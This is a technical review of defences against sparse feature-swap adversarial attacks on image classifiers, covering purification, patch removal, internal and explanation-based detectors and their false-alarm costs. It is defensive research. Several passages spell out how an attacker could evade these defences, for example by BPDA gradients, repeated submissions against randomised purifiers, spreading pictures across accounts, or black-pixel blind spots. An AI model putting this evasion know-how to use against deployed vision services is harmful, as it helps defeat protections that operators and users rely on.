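Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed removing detail that a classifier doesn't need, either by smoothing the image or by using fewer colour levels. With 3 bits per channel there are eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. A small adversarial change from 0.45 to 0.48 disappears, because both values round to 3/7. A swap from 0.5 to 0.8 remains, because 0.8 rounds to 6/7 and 0.5 to 4/7 at most. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Xu and colleagues also found in tests that fewer colour levels worked well against small changes across the picture and less well against few-pixel attacks, while smoothing worked against few-pixel attacks.

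They used squeezing mainly to detect adversarial images. The classifier labels the picture before and after squeezing, and a large difference between the two sets of probabilities flags the picture as adversarial. Against eleven non-adaptive attacks, including two few-pixel ones, a combination of squeezers detected 98% of successful adversarial images on handwritten digits and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives.

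That success is partly due to how little the attacks change the image. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that slight smoothing undoes the Carlini-Wagner attack because its changes are so small. XSub isn't designed to keep its changes small, so some of its images could be too far past the boundary between classes for a small correction to bring them back.

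JPEG compression cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest patterns. Changing a single pixel slightly changes the strengths of all 64. Raising a pixel from 0.5 to 0.8, which is 77 on the 0-to-255 scale, changes the strength of any one pattern by at most 19, and heavy compression can round much of that away. A solid block of swapped pixels mostly affects the smooth patterns, which JPEG preserves.

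Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, tested JPEG compression against an attack called JSMA. Like XSub, JSMA changes the pixels with the highest importance scores, but it uses gradients to score them and has no donor. On ImageNet pictures that the network originally classified correctly, accuracy was 25.5% under attack and 91.6% after JPEG. Without an attack, JPEG lowered accuracy on these pictures from 100% to 96.1%. Prakash and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which JPEG reduced clean accuracy by 8%. Evidence on one-pixel attacks is harder to find. Morshed and colleagues report that JPEG cut attack success to 12.5%, but that figure is for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel.

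The rounding in JPEG compression has no useful gradient, but an attacker can work around this with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attacker runs the real compression when checking a picture but computes gradients as if compression changed nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this works fairly well against JPEG and simple averaging filters because they leave a picture almost unchanged.

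### Replacing pixels one at a time

Pixel deflection, Prakash and colleagues' defence, adds noise on purpose. The program replaces a random pixel with another from a small square around it, and repeats this 100 times. It then smooths the picture with wavelets, which separate coarse structure from fine detail so the program can reduce weak detail without blurring strong edges. With a majority vote over ten runs, accuracy under the JSMA attack rose from 25.5% to 97.0%, and accuracy on clean images was 98.9%.

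The defence rarely works by overwriting the attacked pixels. A hundred replacements affect only about 0.1% of an ImageNet-sized picture, so each swapped pixel has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being overwritten. The chance is even lower for a feature swap, because the program uses a map of the network's activity to steer replacements away from the main object, where a swap is most likely to be. Even so, replacement without any smoothing brought accuracy under JSMA to 95.7%. This is probably because JSMA stops as soon as the network outputs the target label, so a little extra noise can restore the correct one. The same may not be true of XSub.

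Making more replacements isn't a solution. With 10,000 replacements and no vote over several runs, accuracy fell to 80.3% on clean images and 67.7% under JSMA. On a CIFAR-10 picture, even the standard 100 would affect a tenth of the pixels. Prakash and colleagues left out the one-pixel attack because it scales poorly to large pictures. Their attackers had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the defence, so the 97% is best read as a result against an unprepared attacker. BPDA was designed to attack defences that can't be differentiated through, a property Prakash and colleagues considered an advantage of random replacement.

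Selective repair tries to find the attacked pixels and leave the rest alone. Arvidsson and colleagues summarise several versions:

- Tso and colleagues compare each pixel with its neighbours and replace it with a neighbour's value if the difference is too large. They report protection rates of 90% to 92% against attacks on 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 pixels.
- Chen and colleagues' Patch Selection Denoiser removes suspicious pixels in small patches and stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks. It runs on every picture, attacked or not, which degrades clean ones.
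- Husnoo and a colleague split the picture into a regular background and a few outliers, then discard the outliers. Morshed and colleagues give their success as 98.7%, with a setting that somebody has to tune by hand.
- Bracamonte and colleagues attack the picture a second time, since an image that has already crossed a class boundary tends to go back to its original label. They report defence rates of 93% to 95%.

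These are better than the median filter's roughly 50%, though each team chose its own networks and settings. Morshed and colleagues' table is little help on side effects because its entry for the Patch Selection Denoiser lists altered clean images as a limitation but also reports that clean images stay intact.

The comparison with neighbours should work best on clipped XSub pixels, which are black, white or a fully saturated colour. A plain swap uses colours from a real photograph, so in a detailed part of the image, a donor pixel may differ from its neighbours no more than an original pixel would. A threshold low enough to catch it would also erase whiskers and other fine detail. If the swapped pixels touch one another, the repair may copy one donor pixel over another. We can't tell from the tests with up to 15 pixels how often this would happen, because the attacker had no reason to group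 the pixels.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and small images. Morshed and colleagues searched for one-pixel studies up to February 2026 and found almost no measurements on vision transformers.

### Rebuilding the picture with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how to use one for cleaning. The defender adds random noise to the submitted picture, has the model remove it, and classifies the result. The noisy picture is

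√a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

where *a* falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Take *a* = 0.9 and pixel values from −1 to 1, the usual scale for these models. The noise then has a typical size of 0.32. An ordinary adversarial change of 8/255 shrinks to 0.06 and gets lost in it. A pixel that has gone from black to white still differs by 1.9, six times the noise.

Noise alone therefore doesn't hide a swap, and the outcome depends on what the model has learned about natural pictures. It would probably smooth away a lone white dot on a cat's face but keep a coherent piece of another photograph, perhaps with sharper edges. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists two main weaknesses of existing methods: they are slow, and they perform poorly on unrestricted adversarial images, which are not limited to small changes. A feature swap with many pixels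 is more like those images than like the faint noise that diffusion cleaning handles well.

Adding the same amount of noise everywhere also harms the parts of the image that nobody attacked. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, call this a fundamental flaw and use interpretability methods to vary the noise across the image. They tested this on other attacks, but it could suit feature swaps if the strongest noise goes to the regions the classifier relies on most, since an explanation-guided attacker targets the same regions.

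Cleaning seldom restores the original image, but it can work without doing so. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers mostly smooth adversarial changes into a weaker, more uniform response instead of reversing them. The same experiments showed that BPDA is much less effective against diffusion than against JPEG. This is because BPDA computes gradients as if cleaning left the image unchanged, and those gradients are poor for a diffusion model, which visibly alters even clean images.

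That makes BPDA a weak test of diffusion, and stronger attacks have done better. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, attackers have broken DiffPure, the standard defence of this type, by computing gradients through the entire denoising process, one segment at a time to save memory. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps. After 100 rounds, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine of about 64 pictures. The test took two days on two high-end graphics cards, each processing 16 pictures a day. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since the purifier produces a different picture each time and sometimes spoils one that the classifier would have got right.

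An XSub attacker, who sees only labels and attributions, couldn't compute those gradients. But because the cleaning is random, the attacker could submit the same altered picture repeatedly until one of the cleaned versions fools the classifier. A service could prevent this by storing its first answer for each picture and returning that answer every time.

### Removing a pasted object

Filters, reduced colour depth, JPEG compression, pixel deflection and pixel-by-pixel repair can't remove a pasted baseball, because most of its pixels resemble their neighbours and its colours are normal. At best, these methods would soften its outline. Whole-picture diffusion might alter the object, but removing it would require adding so much noise that it would probably damage the rest of the picture.

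Some defences look for a whole region instead. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to find adversarial patches, which are usually small areas of garish, computer-generated texture. The defence then sets the patch's pixels to zero. *DiffPAD* (2024) uses a diffusion model to both find and replace the patch. It shrinks the picture, rebuilds it at full size, and looks for the area where the rebuilt version differs most from the submitted one. It then fills that area with content that fits the surroundings.

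Both methods could remove a pasted region once they had found it, but finding it is harder. PatchZero relies on patches being highly textured and unlike natural images, and a region cut from a real photograph may be neither. *DiffPAD* may have the same difficulty, because a diffusion model trained on photographs should rebuild baseballs and whales about equally well. Defences that mask one area after another don't need to recognise the patch, and some have mathematical guarantees.

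Even a perfect patch remover can't bring back the features the attacker overwrote, which in feature swapping are the ones the classifier relied on most. This hardly matters for a single pixel, since its neighbours are a good guide to what was there, but losing a larger region could still make the classifier get the image wrong. In the invented cat example, hiding the ears lowered the probability of "cat" from 91% to 30%. Removing a region pasted over the ears would leave the probability about as low, unless the replacement happened to look like ears.

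## Can a detector notice the swap inside the network?

Beatrix seems to be the only detector that anyone has tested on XSub, and it flagged between 9% and 56% of the altered pictures. Most of those pictures contained pixel values that a simple range check would also have caught, and the test left out XSub's most successful one-pixel setting. Three detectors from 2026 often flag more than 90% of attacks in their own tests, but only one has results for few-pixel changes, and none has results for swaps.

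### How Beatrix compares a picture with its class

A convolutional network turns a picture into feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly each learned pattern is present at each position. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a detector designed to find backdoor inputs, which are pictures that carry a trigger, by checking which feature maps are active together. They reasoned that if a trigger makes the network call a cat a truck, the activity in the middle layers will still differ from that of a real truck picture.

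The same reasoning could apply to a feature swap, so it made sense to try Beatrix on XSub. But the network has not been trained to respond strongly to an ordinary swap, so the swap may leave a weaker trace than a trigger does.

Beatrix uses a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of feature maps. It calculates each entry by multiplying the two maps position by position and adding up the results. Suppose a whisker map is 2, 1, 0, 0 and a fur map is 1, 1, 0, 0. Their entry is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If the fur activity moves to the last two positions, the entry drops to 0, even though each map's total activity is unchanged.

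The program also computes higher-order versions, in which it raises each value to the power *p* before multiplying and takes the *p*-th root of the sum. The whisker map's entry with itself is normally 2² + 1² = 5. At the fourth order it is about 4.004, almost exactly the 4 that the strongest value would give alone. Higher orders therefore give more weight to the strongest activity. Ma and colleagues used orders one to four in most tests because going higher took longer and didn't reduce false positives.

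For each class, the defender computes these entries for a small set of clean images, 30 in the main experiments. The defender finds each entry's median and its median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from that median. A few odd images hardly affect either number. Any value within ten MADs of the median counts as normal. If the median is 3 and the MAD is 0.1, the normal range is 2 to 4. A value of 3.9 in a new image adds nothing to the image's suspicion score, while a value of 5 adds (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. The final score is the average of these amounts over all entries.

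Ten MADs is a wide margin, equal to about 6.7 standard deviations if the values follow a normal distribution. A layer with 512 feature maps has 131,328 entries per order, so a large change in a few of them would barely move the average. A picture therefore stands out only if a swapped pixel changes many pairs of maps, or changes some of them enormously.

The defender sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the clean images' scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of clean images should trigger an alarm.

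On CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 99.0% of backdoor pictures that each had a different trigger, the task it was made for, with a false positive rate of about 5%. Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled the network's training and pushed the Gram matrices of triggered pictures towards those of clean ones. With a weak push, Beatrix caught 87.2% at a 1% false positive rate. With the strongest push that left a working network, it caught 14.0%, but accuracy on clean pictures also fell from 92.7% to 69.5%, which a defender would probably notice. An intermediate push is more worrying because detection fell to 51.7% while clean accuracy was still 89.8% and the trigger still worked 94.6% of the time.

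Some newer backdoors evade Beatrix without such effort. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes one whose target class had an anomaly score of 1.30 on CIFAR-10, far below the alarm threshold of about 7.39. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted Beatrix to networks that label every pixel of an image and found it ineffective there.

### What happened when Beatrix met XSub

Vu and colleagues ran Beatrix on CIFAR-10 with one swapped pixel (K = 1). They set the threshold so that 99% of clean training images passed.

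| Alpha | Detection rate at beta = 10 | Detection rate at beta = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.68% | 49.26% |
| 5 | 11.68% | 52.02% |
| 10 | 12.40% | 55.56% |

Raising beta from 10 to 100 increased the detection rate by 40 to 43 percentage points, while raising alpha from 1 to 10 increased it by four to six. This fits the idea that Beatrix reacts to the size of the inserted value. Even with alpha at 1 and beta at 100, which makes the new pixel 100 times as bright as the donor's, Beatrix missed about half of the pictures.

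For the attacks in the table, a one-line range check on the input would probably detect the swap much better than Beatrix. Even with beta at 10 and alpha at 1, any donor value above a tenth of full brightness exceeds the valid maximum after the swap, so only pictures whose donor pixel was nearly black would pass.

Vu and colleagues conclude that XSub is robust against defences, but their test is too narrow to support that. They left out alpha = 100 with beta = 1, the setting they call the strongest. Its pixel values are about as extreme as those at beta = 100, but negative. If Beatrix's detection depends on the magnitude of pixel values, its detection rate at this setting would probably be closer to 50% than to 9%. The low rates in the table come from beta = 10, for which they give no exact success rate and say only that the attack beat EG-Booster.

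They also didn't report results for larger K, for Imagenette, or for swaps clipped to the valid range, which matter most for any service that accepts ordinary image files. They left out plain swaps (alpha = beta = 1) too. Clipped and plain swaps should both disturb the network less than the pictures in the table, so Beatrix would probably catch fewer of them when K = 1. With 90 swapped pixels the disturbance would be larger, and it's hard to guess how many Beatrix would catch.

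The detection rates also cover every altered picture, including those that failed to fool the classifier. At alpha = 1 and beta = 100, XSub's success rate is between 57% and 77%, based on the published figures. The share of pictures that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 51%. A defender mainly needs to know this share, which Vu and colleagues could have calculated from their own results.

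They don't report how many clean test images Beatrix flagged. The 1% false positive rate is a target based on training images, and the rate on new images may be higher.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million pictures, 100 of which contain a swap, and Beatrix performs as it did in the table. At a 1% false positive rate, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches between 9 and 56 of the swapped pictures. At best, one alarm in 180 is real, and at worst, one in about 1,150.

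A better detection rate wouldn't solve this. Even if Beatrix caught all 100 swaps, it would still raise 100 false alarms for each real one. With 56 catches, real alarms would match false ones only if the false positive rate were about 0.006%, or one clean picture in 18,000. Thirty clean images per class are too few to set a threshold that strict. On CIFAR-10 they add up to 300 images, so even the 99% threshold depends on the three highest scores.

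Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the service does with flagged pictures. Running a second classifier on each one adds little computation. If a person spends ten seconds on each one, the work takes about 28 hours and finds at most 56 swaps. If the service rejects them automatically, it turns away 10,000 pictures from innocent users.

### Two detectors built on vision-language models

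A vision-language model handles both pictures and text. CLIP, a well-known example, turns a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each picture with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. They condense the similarities into 43 numbers, which measure how strongly the picture matches each subject, whether related phrases get similar scores, how far the picture departs from clean ones, and how much its scores change after a slight shift, blur or contrast adjustment. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, then decides whether the picture is adversarial.

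The tests used CLIP-style models on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, three collections of small pictures. When the training and test pictures came from the same kind of attack, the detector's AUC was between 0.91 and nearly 1. A detector trained only on projected gradient descent still scored at least 0.90 on four other attacks. In one CIFAR-10 test, it caught 92.85% of attacked pictures at a 5% false positive rate. Without the graph, clean-reference and stability measurements, it caught 74.10%.

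The adaptive test was much harder. Vashagh and Razavi-Far optimised attacks against the detector as well as the classifier, and the average AUC fell to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10. Four older detectors did worse, with averages of 0.65 to 0.75 across the two datasets. There is no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate for this test, but an AUC of 0.79 means the detector rates a random clean picture as more suspicious than a random attacked one about one time in five, which is far too often for the million-picture service.

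Four of the five attacks change pixel values across the picture, and the fifth bends the picture slightly. None was sparse or used a donor image. The stability measurements might help detect an isolated swapped pixel, because blurring would weaken it and could change the scores. A pasted baseball would probably survive a slight blur and match the phrases about objects, as a real baseball does.

These tests also don't match XSub's usual target, because the attack and the detector used the same CLIP-style model. A service with an ordinary convolutional classifier would have to run CLIP alongside it, and pixels chosen to fool the classifier might hardly affect CLIP, which would leave the detector little to find.

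*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that works inside a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, an added network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a small selection of features. This one has 32,768 features and uses 64 at a time. Using 100 attacked and 800 clean pictures, the researchers identified 256 features that respond more to attacked pictures than to clean ones. SAEgis counts how many of these features are active in each part of a new picture, averages the counts, and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

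The tests used two collections of everyday photographs and one of medical images, each with 100 clean and 100 attacked test pictures. The best version, which combined three layers, caught 97.0% of attacks on average when the examples and the test pictures came from the same collection, and 96.2% when they came from different collections.

The false positive rate was less stable. The researchers used 100 clean images to set the threshold for a 2% target, so the threshold depended on the two or three highest scores. When they chose the features and threshold using medical images and tested on everyday photographs, SAEgis caught every picture from one recent attack but also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean ones. A service could see a similar rise in false positives if its users started sending a new kind of picture, even without an attack.

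SAEgis has no published adaptive test, and the three attacks used against it weren't sparse and didn't swap features. It averages the number of active suspicious features over all parts of the picture, which could make it weak against small swaps. If the model divides a picture into 256 parts and a swap activates 20 extra suspicious features in each of two parts, the average rises by only 40/256, or about 0.16. The feature selection does allow for local attacks by giving credit for a strong response in one place, but the final score counts only how many features are active, not how strongly. A small swap would therefore be hard to detect unless its effects spread to other parts of the picture within the network.

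### Testing a batch of pictures

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whether a batch of pictures as a whole differs from a reference set of clean pictures, without identifying which ones are adversarial. This avoids judging pictures one at a time, which they describe as nearly as hard as building a robust classifier.

USAD uses the activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer to measure how widely the pictures in a batch are spread out. It also measures how each picture's activity varies when random noise is added several times, since adversarial pictures often lie close to a boundary between classes. USAD compares the batch with the reference set, then shuffles the two together, splits them at random, and repeats the comparison many times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it raises an alarm. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%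 per clean batch if the reference set represents the service's normal pictures.

USAD is the only one of the three detectors with results for sparse changes. Zhou and colleagues used an attack called Sparse-PGD to alter 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per CIFAR-10 picture, and USAD detected nearly every batch. This is the most encouraging result so far for detecting swaps, because the range includes the 90 pixels of XSub's most successful attack. But Sparse-PGD doesn't swap features. It uses the classifier's gradients to choose its changes and has no donor image. A plain swap may alter the network's activity less, which would make it less effective and harder to detect.

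USAD also performed well in its adaptive test, in which the attacker tried both to fool the classifier and to keep USAD's score low. It detected 81.8% of batches of 10 pictures, 99.8% of batches of 20, and essentially all larger ones. The measurement of spread alone detected only 18.6% of the batches of 10, so much of the detection depended on the noise measurement. The attacker in this test changed every pixel slightly, and there are no results for an adaptive attacker limited to a few pixels.

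In these tests, every picture in the batch was adversarial. Detection is much harder when most are clean, as Zhou and colleagues found with ordinary projected gradient descent:

| Attacked share of the batch | Alarm rate, 50 pictures | Alarm rate, 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

About 5% of clean batches also cause an alarm, so the 5.0% in the bottom row is no better than chance. The million-picture service would have 20,000 batches of 50 pictures, and about 1,000 of them would cause false alarms. At most 100 batches would contain swapped pictures, usually just one per batch, and USAD would flag about five of those batches by chance.

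Harmless changes in the pictures can raise the false alarm rate further. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the two measurements flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches. Zhou and colleagues showed that raising the threshold could reduce the false alarm rate to 1% while still detecting more than 99% of fully attacked batches.

USAD would be more useful if the service tested each account's pictures separately. An XSub attacker submits each picture twice, before and after the swap, so about half of the account's pictures would be altered. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, USAD flagged 90% of 50-picture batches when 40% of the pictures were adversarial. The service could slow a flagged account down or send its pictures to a person for review. But an attacker who needs only a few wrong labels, or who spreads the pictures over many accounts, would never fill a 50-picture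 batch.

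## Can an explanation reveal that features were swapped?

A successful swap should show up in the classifier's explanation, because the donor's pixels have to account for the new label. Between 2018 and 2024, several groups built detectors on this idea, and some caught more than 95% of attacked pictures in their own tests, but none of those tests included a feature swap. SentiNet, the closest design, would probably catch a donor region that makes the classifier assign the donor's label to any picture it is pasted into, but miss one that works only in the picture it was chosen for.

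### What a swap does to an attribution map

Suppose a swap changes the classifier's label from "cat" to "truck", and the service then explains the "truck" label. The classifier gives "truck" a probability of 55%, compared with 10% when none of the image is visible, so the SHAP scores must add up to 45 percentage points.

If one swapped pixel caused the change, it should get most of those points, and the map would show a single bright dot. In a real truck picture, the wheels, cab and windows would each get some of the points. If 90 swapped pixels contributed equally, each would get half a point. Deleting any one of them would hardly matter, because the other 89 would keep the label the same. A method that tests pixels one at a time could therefore produce an almost flat map even though the swap caused the entire change. A pasted region should produce a compact bright area, but any ordinary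 photograph of a small object also produces one.

Some attributions also have a blind spot. Integrated gradients score a pixel value as

(value − baseline value) × average gradient along the path

Explanation methods that use a black baseline give a black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever its effect on the label. Clipping turns nearly every XSub pixel black when alpha is 100 and beta is 1, so the swapped pixel would not show up on the map. Methods that replace a pixel with black and check how the output changes have the same problem, since replacing black with black changes nothing. A defender could avoid this by using a second baseline, such as the dataset's average colour.

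### The spread of the scores

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) computed leave-one-out scores by setting one colour value at a time to zero and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The scores varied more in adversarial images than in clean ones, perhaps because attacks push images into an unstable area where many small changes affect the prediction. They measured this spread by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the scores.

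Suppose a tiny picture has eight scores, in percentage points: −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The middle half runs from 0 to 2, so the interquartile range is 2. If a swap raises the top score from 3 to 60, the interquartile range is still 2, but the standard deviation rises from 1.2 to 19.6.

The bright dot from a one-pixel swap would therefore have almost no effect on the interquartile range. Even 90 pixels are under a tenth of a CIFAR-10 picture, so all their scores could fall in the top quarter, which the measure leaves out. The range would then widen only if the swap also spread out the scores of the untouched pixels. The standard deviation looks like the better choice against swaps, and Yang and colleagues found that it did almost as well as the interquartile range on the attacks they tested.

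The spread at the network's output also failed on adversarial images that the network classified with high confidence. A multi-layer version therefore also measures the spread for neurons in the middle layers, and combines the results using a simple classifier trained on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images. Its AUC was between 0.981 and 0.999 against six attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The lowest was for JSMA, the only one of the six that changes just a few pixels. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 46% of JSMA images on that network and 12% on another. On the ResNet, an older detector that uses hidden-layer activity and no attributions had a higher AUC only against JSMA.

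Later work suggests spread is an unreliable signal in general. A 2023 paper titled *SoK* (not the privacy review of the same short name) describes a re-test with simple thresholds and projected gradient descent. The best threshold caught 93.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, but it flagged small spreads, whereas the threshold for handwritten digits flagged large ones. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect may not know whether a large or a small spread is suspicious. Integrated gradients showed no significant difference between clean and attacked pictures, and the approach didn't suit ImageNet-sized images.

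### SHAP values from the last hidden layer

A network's last hidden layer combines the outputs of earlier layers into a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, which the network then uses to score the classes. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) calculated SHAP values for this layer instead of for the pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 neurons in this layer and ten classes, so each picture has 640 values, which they call its signature.

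Clean pictures of the same class had similar signatures. When an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat, the signature kept some of the car pattern and gained part of the cat pattern. The detector is a small neural network that learned to separate about 19,500 clean signatures from 10,100 attacked ones. It doesn't directly compare a picture with the usual pattern for its class.

The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. It did about as well on attacks that Fidel and colleagues had excluded from its training, which suggests it may also detect feature swaps. They left attacks designed to evade the detector to future work, and noted that such attacks are harder to build because an attacker can't easily compute gradients through the SHAP calculation.

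Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, trained even simpler detectors on pixel-level SHAP values from 10,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was about 99% or higher in every test, but all the attacks belonged to one family that repeats small gradient steps. The attacked pictures had smaller SHAP values than the clean ones, which Saito and Wang interpreted as a lack of evidence for the wrong label. This doesn't fit easily with the wider spread that Yang and colleagues saw. A swap adds real evidence from another class, so it might not make the SHAP values smaller at all.

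A feature swap would be expected to produce a signature that mixes two classes, so signatures are reasonable to test. However, a single pixel from a picture of a truck carries little information about the truck, and 90 pixels matched by rank lose its shape. The last layer might then show a strange pattern that belongs to neither class, and a detector trained on other attacks might or might not recognise it. If a pasted region puts a whale and a baseball in the same picture, the signature should mix both classes, but so should the signature of an unaltered photograph of both.

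### Masking the highest-scoring pixels

If a label depends on a few swapped pixels, removing those pixels should change the label. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, rank the pixels by integrated gradients, turn the top few black and run the classifier again. They repeat this with a larger share of the pixels until the label changes. An image is suspicious if its label changes when only a small share of its pixels are black.

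On ImageNet, they compared what happened after masking the top 0.4% of pixels:

| Pictures | Share that changed label |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| Fast gradient sign method, three strengths | 71–76% |
| Projected gradient descent | 71% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97% |
| Adversarial patches, three kinds | 98–99.7% |

DeepFool, like Carlini-Wagner, searches for a very small change that moves an image across the class boundary. The patches made the network label images "banana", "toaster" or "baseball". They concentrate the evidence for the wrong label in one place, so the masking mostly fell on the patch. Smaller patches were easier to detect.

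The problem is the false positive rate in the clean row. In the earlier example of a service with a million pictures and 100 swaps, a 33% rate means about 330,000 false alarms. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels reduces the rate to 18%, which is still far too high for an alarm used on its own. Jha and colleagues had better results with digits, where 94% of clean images kept their label after the top 10% of attributions were masked. But a digit is a few thick strokes on a black background, so it still looks fairly ordinary when part of a stroke is blacked out.

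Masking works very well against a one-pixel swap, provided that the pixel isn't already black. Masking 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture covers four pixels, so the program would probably remove the swap on its first try. If 90 pixels were swapped, masking four would leave at least 86 of them, and the label could easily stay the same. Masking 9% of the picture should remove most of a 90-pixel swap, but it would presumably change the labels of many clean CIFAR-10 pictures too.

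The 98–99.7% figure is probably too optimistic for a region swap. An optimised patch concentrates a lot of influence in a few pixels, whereas a photograph of a real baseball supports the label "baseball" with its seams, outline and colour, so blacking out some of these leaves the others. A donor region should therefore behave more like the clean pictures, two thirds of which kept their label.

### Adding noise and watching both outputs

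Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add random noise to a submitted picture and measure how far the classifier's logits and its explanation move:

prediction sensitivity = Σ |logit with noise − logit without noise|

attribution sensitivity = Σ |attribution with noise − attribution without noise|

If the logits 4.0, 2.5 and −1.0 become 3.1, 2.9 and −0.6, the prediction sensitivity is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7. The attributions are integrated gradients. The thresholds come from 5,000 clean pictures, but the amount of noise is the amount that worked best against known attacks, so the method depends partly on those attacks.

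Attacked pictures were less stable under noise than clean ones for handwritten digits, but they were more stable on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so an unusually stable picture is suspect on those three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean colour pictures tend to lie near a boundary between classes, while a strong attack takes a picture so far past the boundary that noise makes little difference.

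The tests covered 14 combinations of attack and strength, all of which let the attacker change every pixel by a limited amount. The table gives the average AUC. MagNet is an older detector that flags an image if a network trained on clean images can't rebuild it accurately.

| Data and network | PASA | MagNet | ML-LOO, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
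| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The averages overstate PASA's performance a little, because many of the attacks were stronger than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. At that limit, with the threshold set for 1% false positives, PASA detected 22.6%, 12.8% and 3.2% of the images from three attacks on the ResNet. On the ImageNet ResNet, its AUC against one weak attack was 0.37, which is worse than guessing.

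The unsupervised form of ML-LOO measures the spread of the scores at the output and learns its threshold from clean pictures only. On the CIFAR-10 VGG network it was no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original method, because Bhusal and colleagues used integrated gradients, whereas Yang and colleagues got their best results with leave-one-out and trained the multi-layer version on attacked pictures. Still, the AUC against one family of attacks on ImageNet was between 0.15 and 0.19, which supports the doubts about spread. The spread did separate clean and attacked pictures there, but in the wrong direction, and reversing the rule to correct this would have made detection worse in other cases.

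PASA would be a poor choice for detecting swaps of a few pixels. When Bhusal and colleagues tried an attack that keeps the total size of the change small, PASA's AUC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet fell to 0.59. They also report that applying PASA directly to patches doesn't work. A one-pixel swap that only just changes the label leaves the picture close to the decision boundary, where it should be about as unsteady as a clean picture. A swap of 90 pixels or a whole region might move the picture far enough past the boundary to look too stable, but a very clear, unaltered photograph of a truck might look too stable as well.

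Impossible pixel values could even help the attacker, because PASA scales its noise to the range of values in the picture. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a typical size of 0.15. If one pixel is at −79, the range is about 80 and the noise about 12, which would overwhelm the other pixel values. The outputs might then change a lot, which PASA treats as a sign of a clean picture on CIFAR-10. A check for out-of-range pixel values should therefore run before PASA.

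Bhusal and colleagues also describe the final decision inconsistently. In one place they reject a picture if either measurement is abnormal, and in another they accept it if either is normal. A swap that disturbed only the explanation would be rejected under the first rule and accepted under the second.

The evaluation included attackers who knew about the detector. It used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and the ResNet. The attacker had the network's weights and searched for a picture that fooled the classifier but whose logits, explanation, or both stayed close to the original's.

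| What the attacker imitated | PASA's AUC | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.065 seconds |
| Logits | 0.76 | 0.32 seconds |
| Explanation | 0.75 | 26 seconds |
| Both | 0.69 | 28 seconds |

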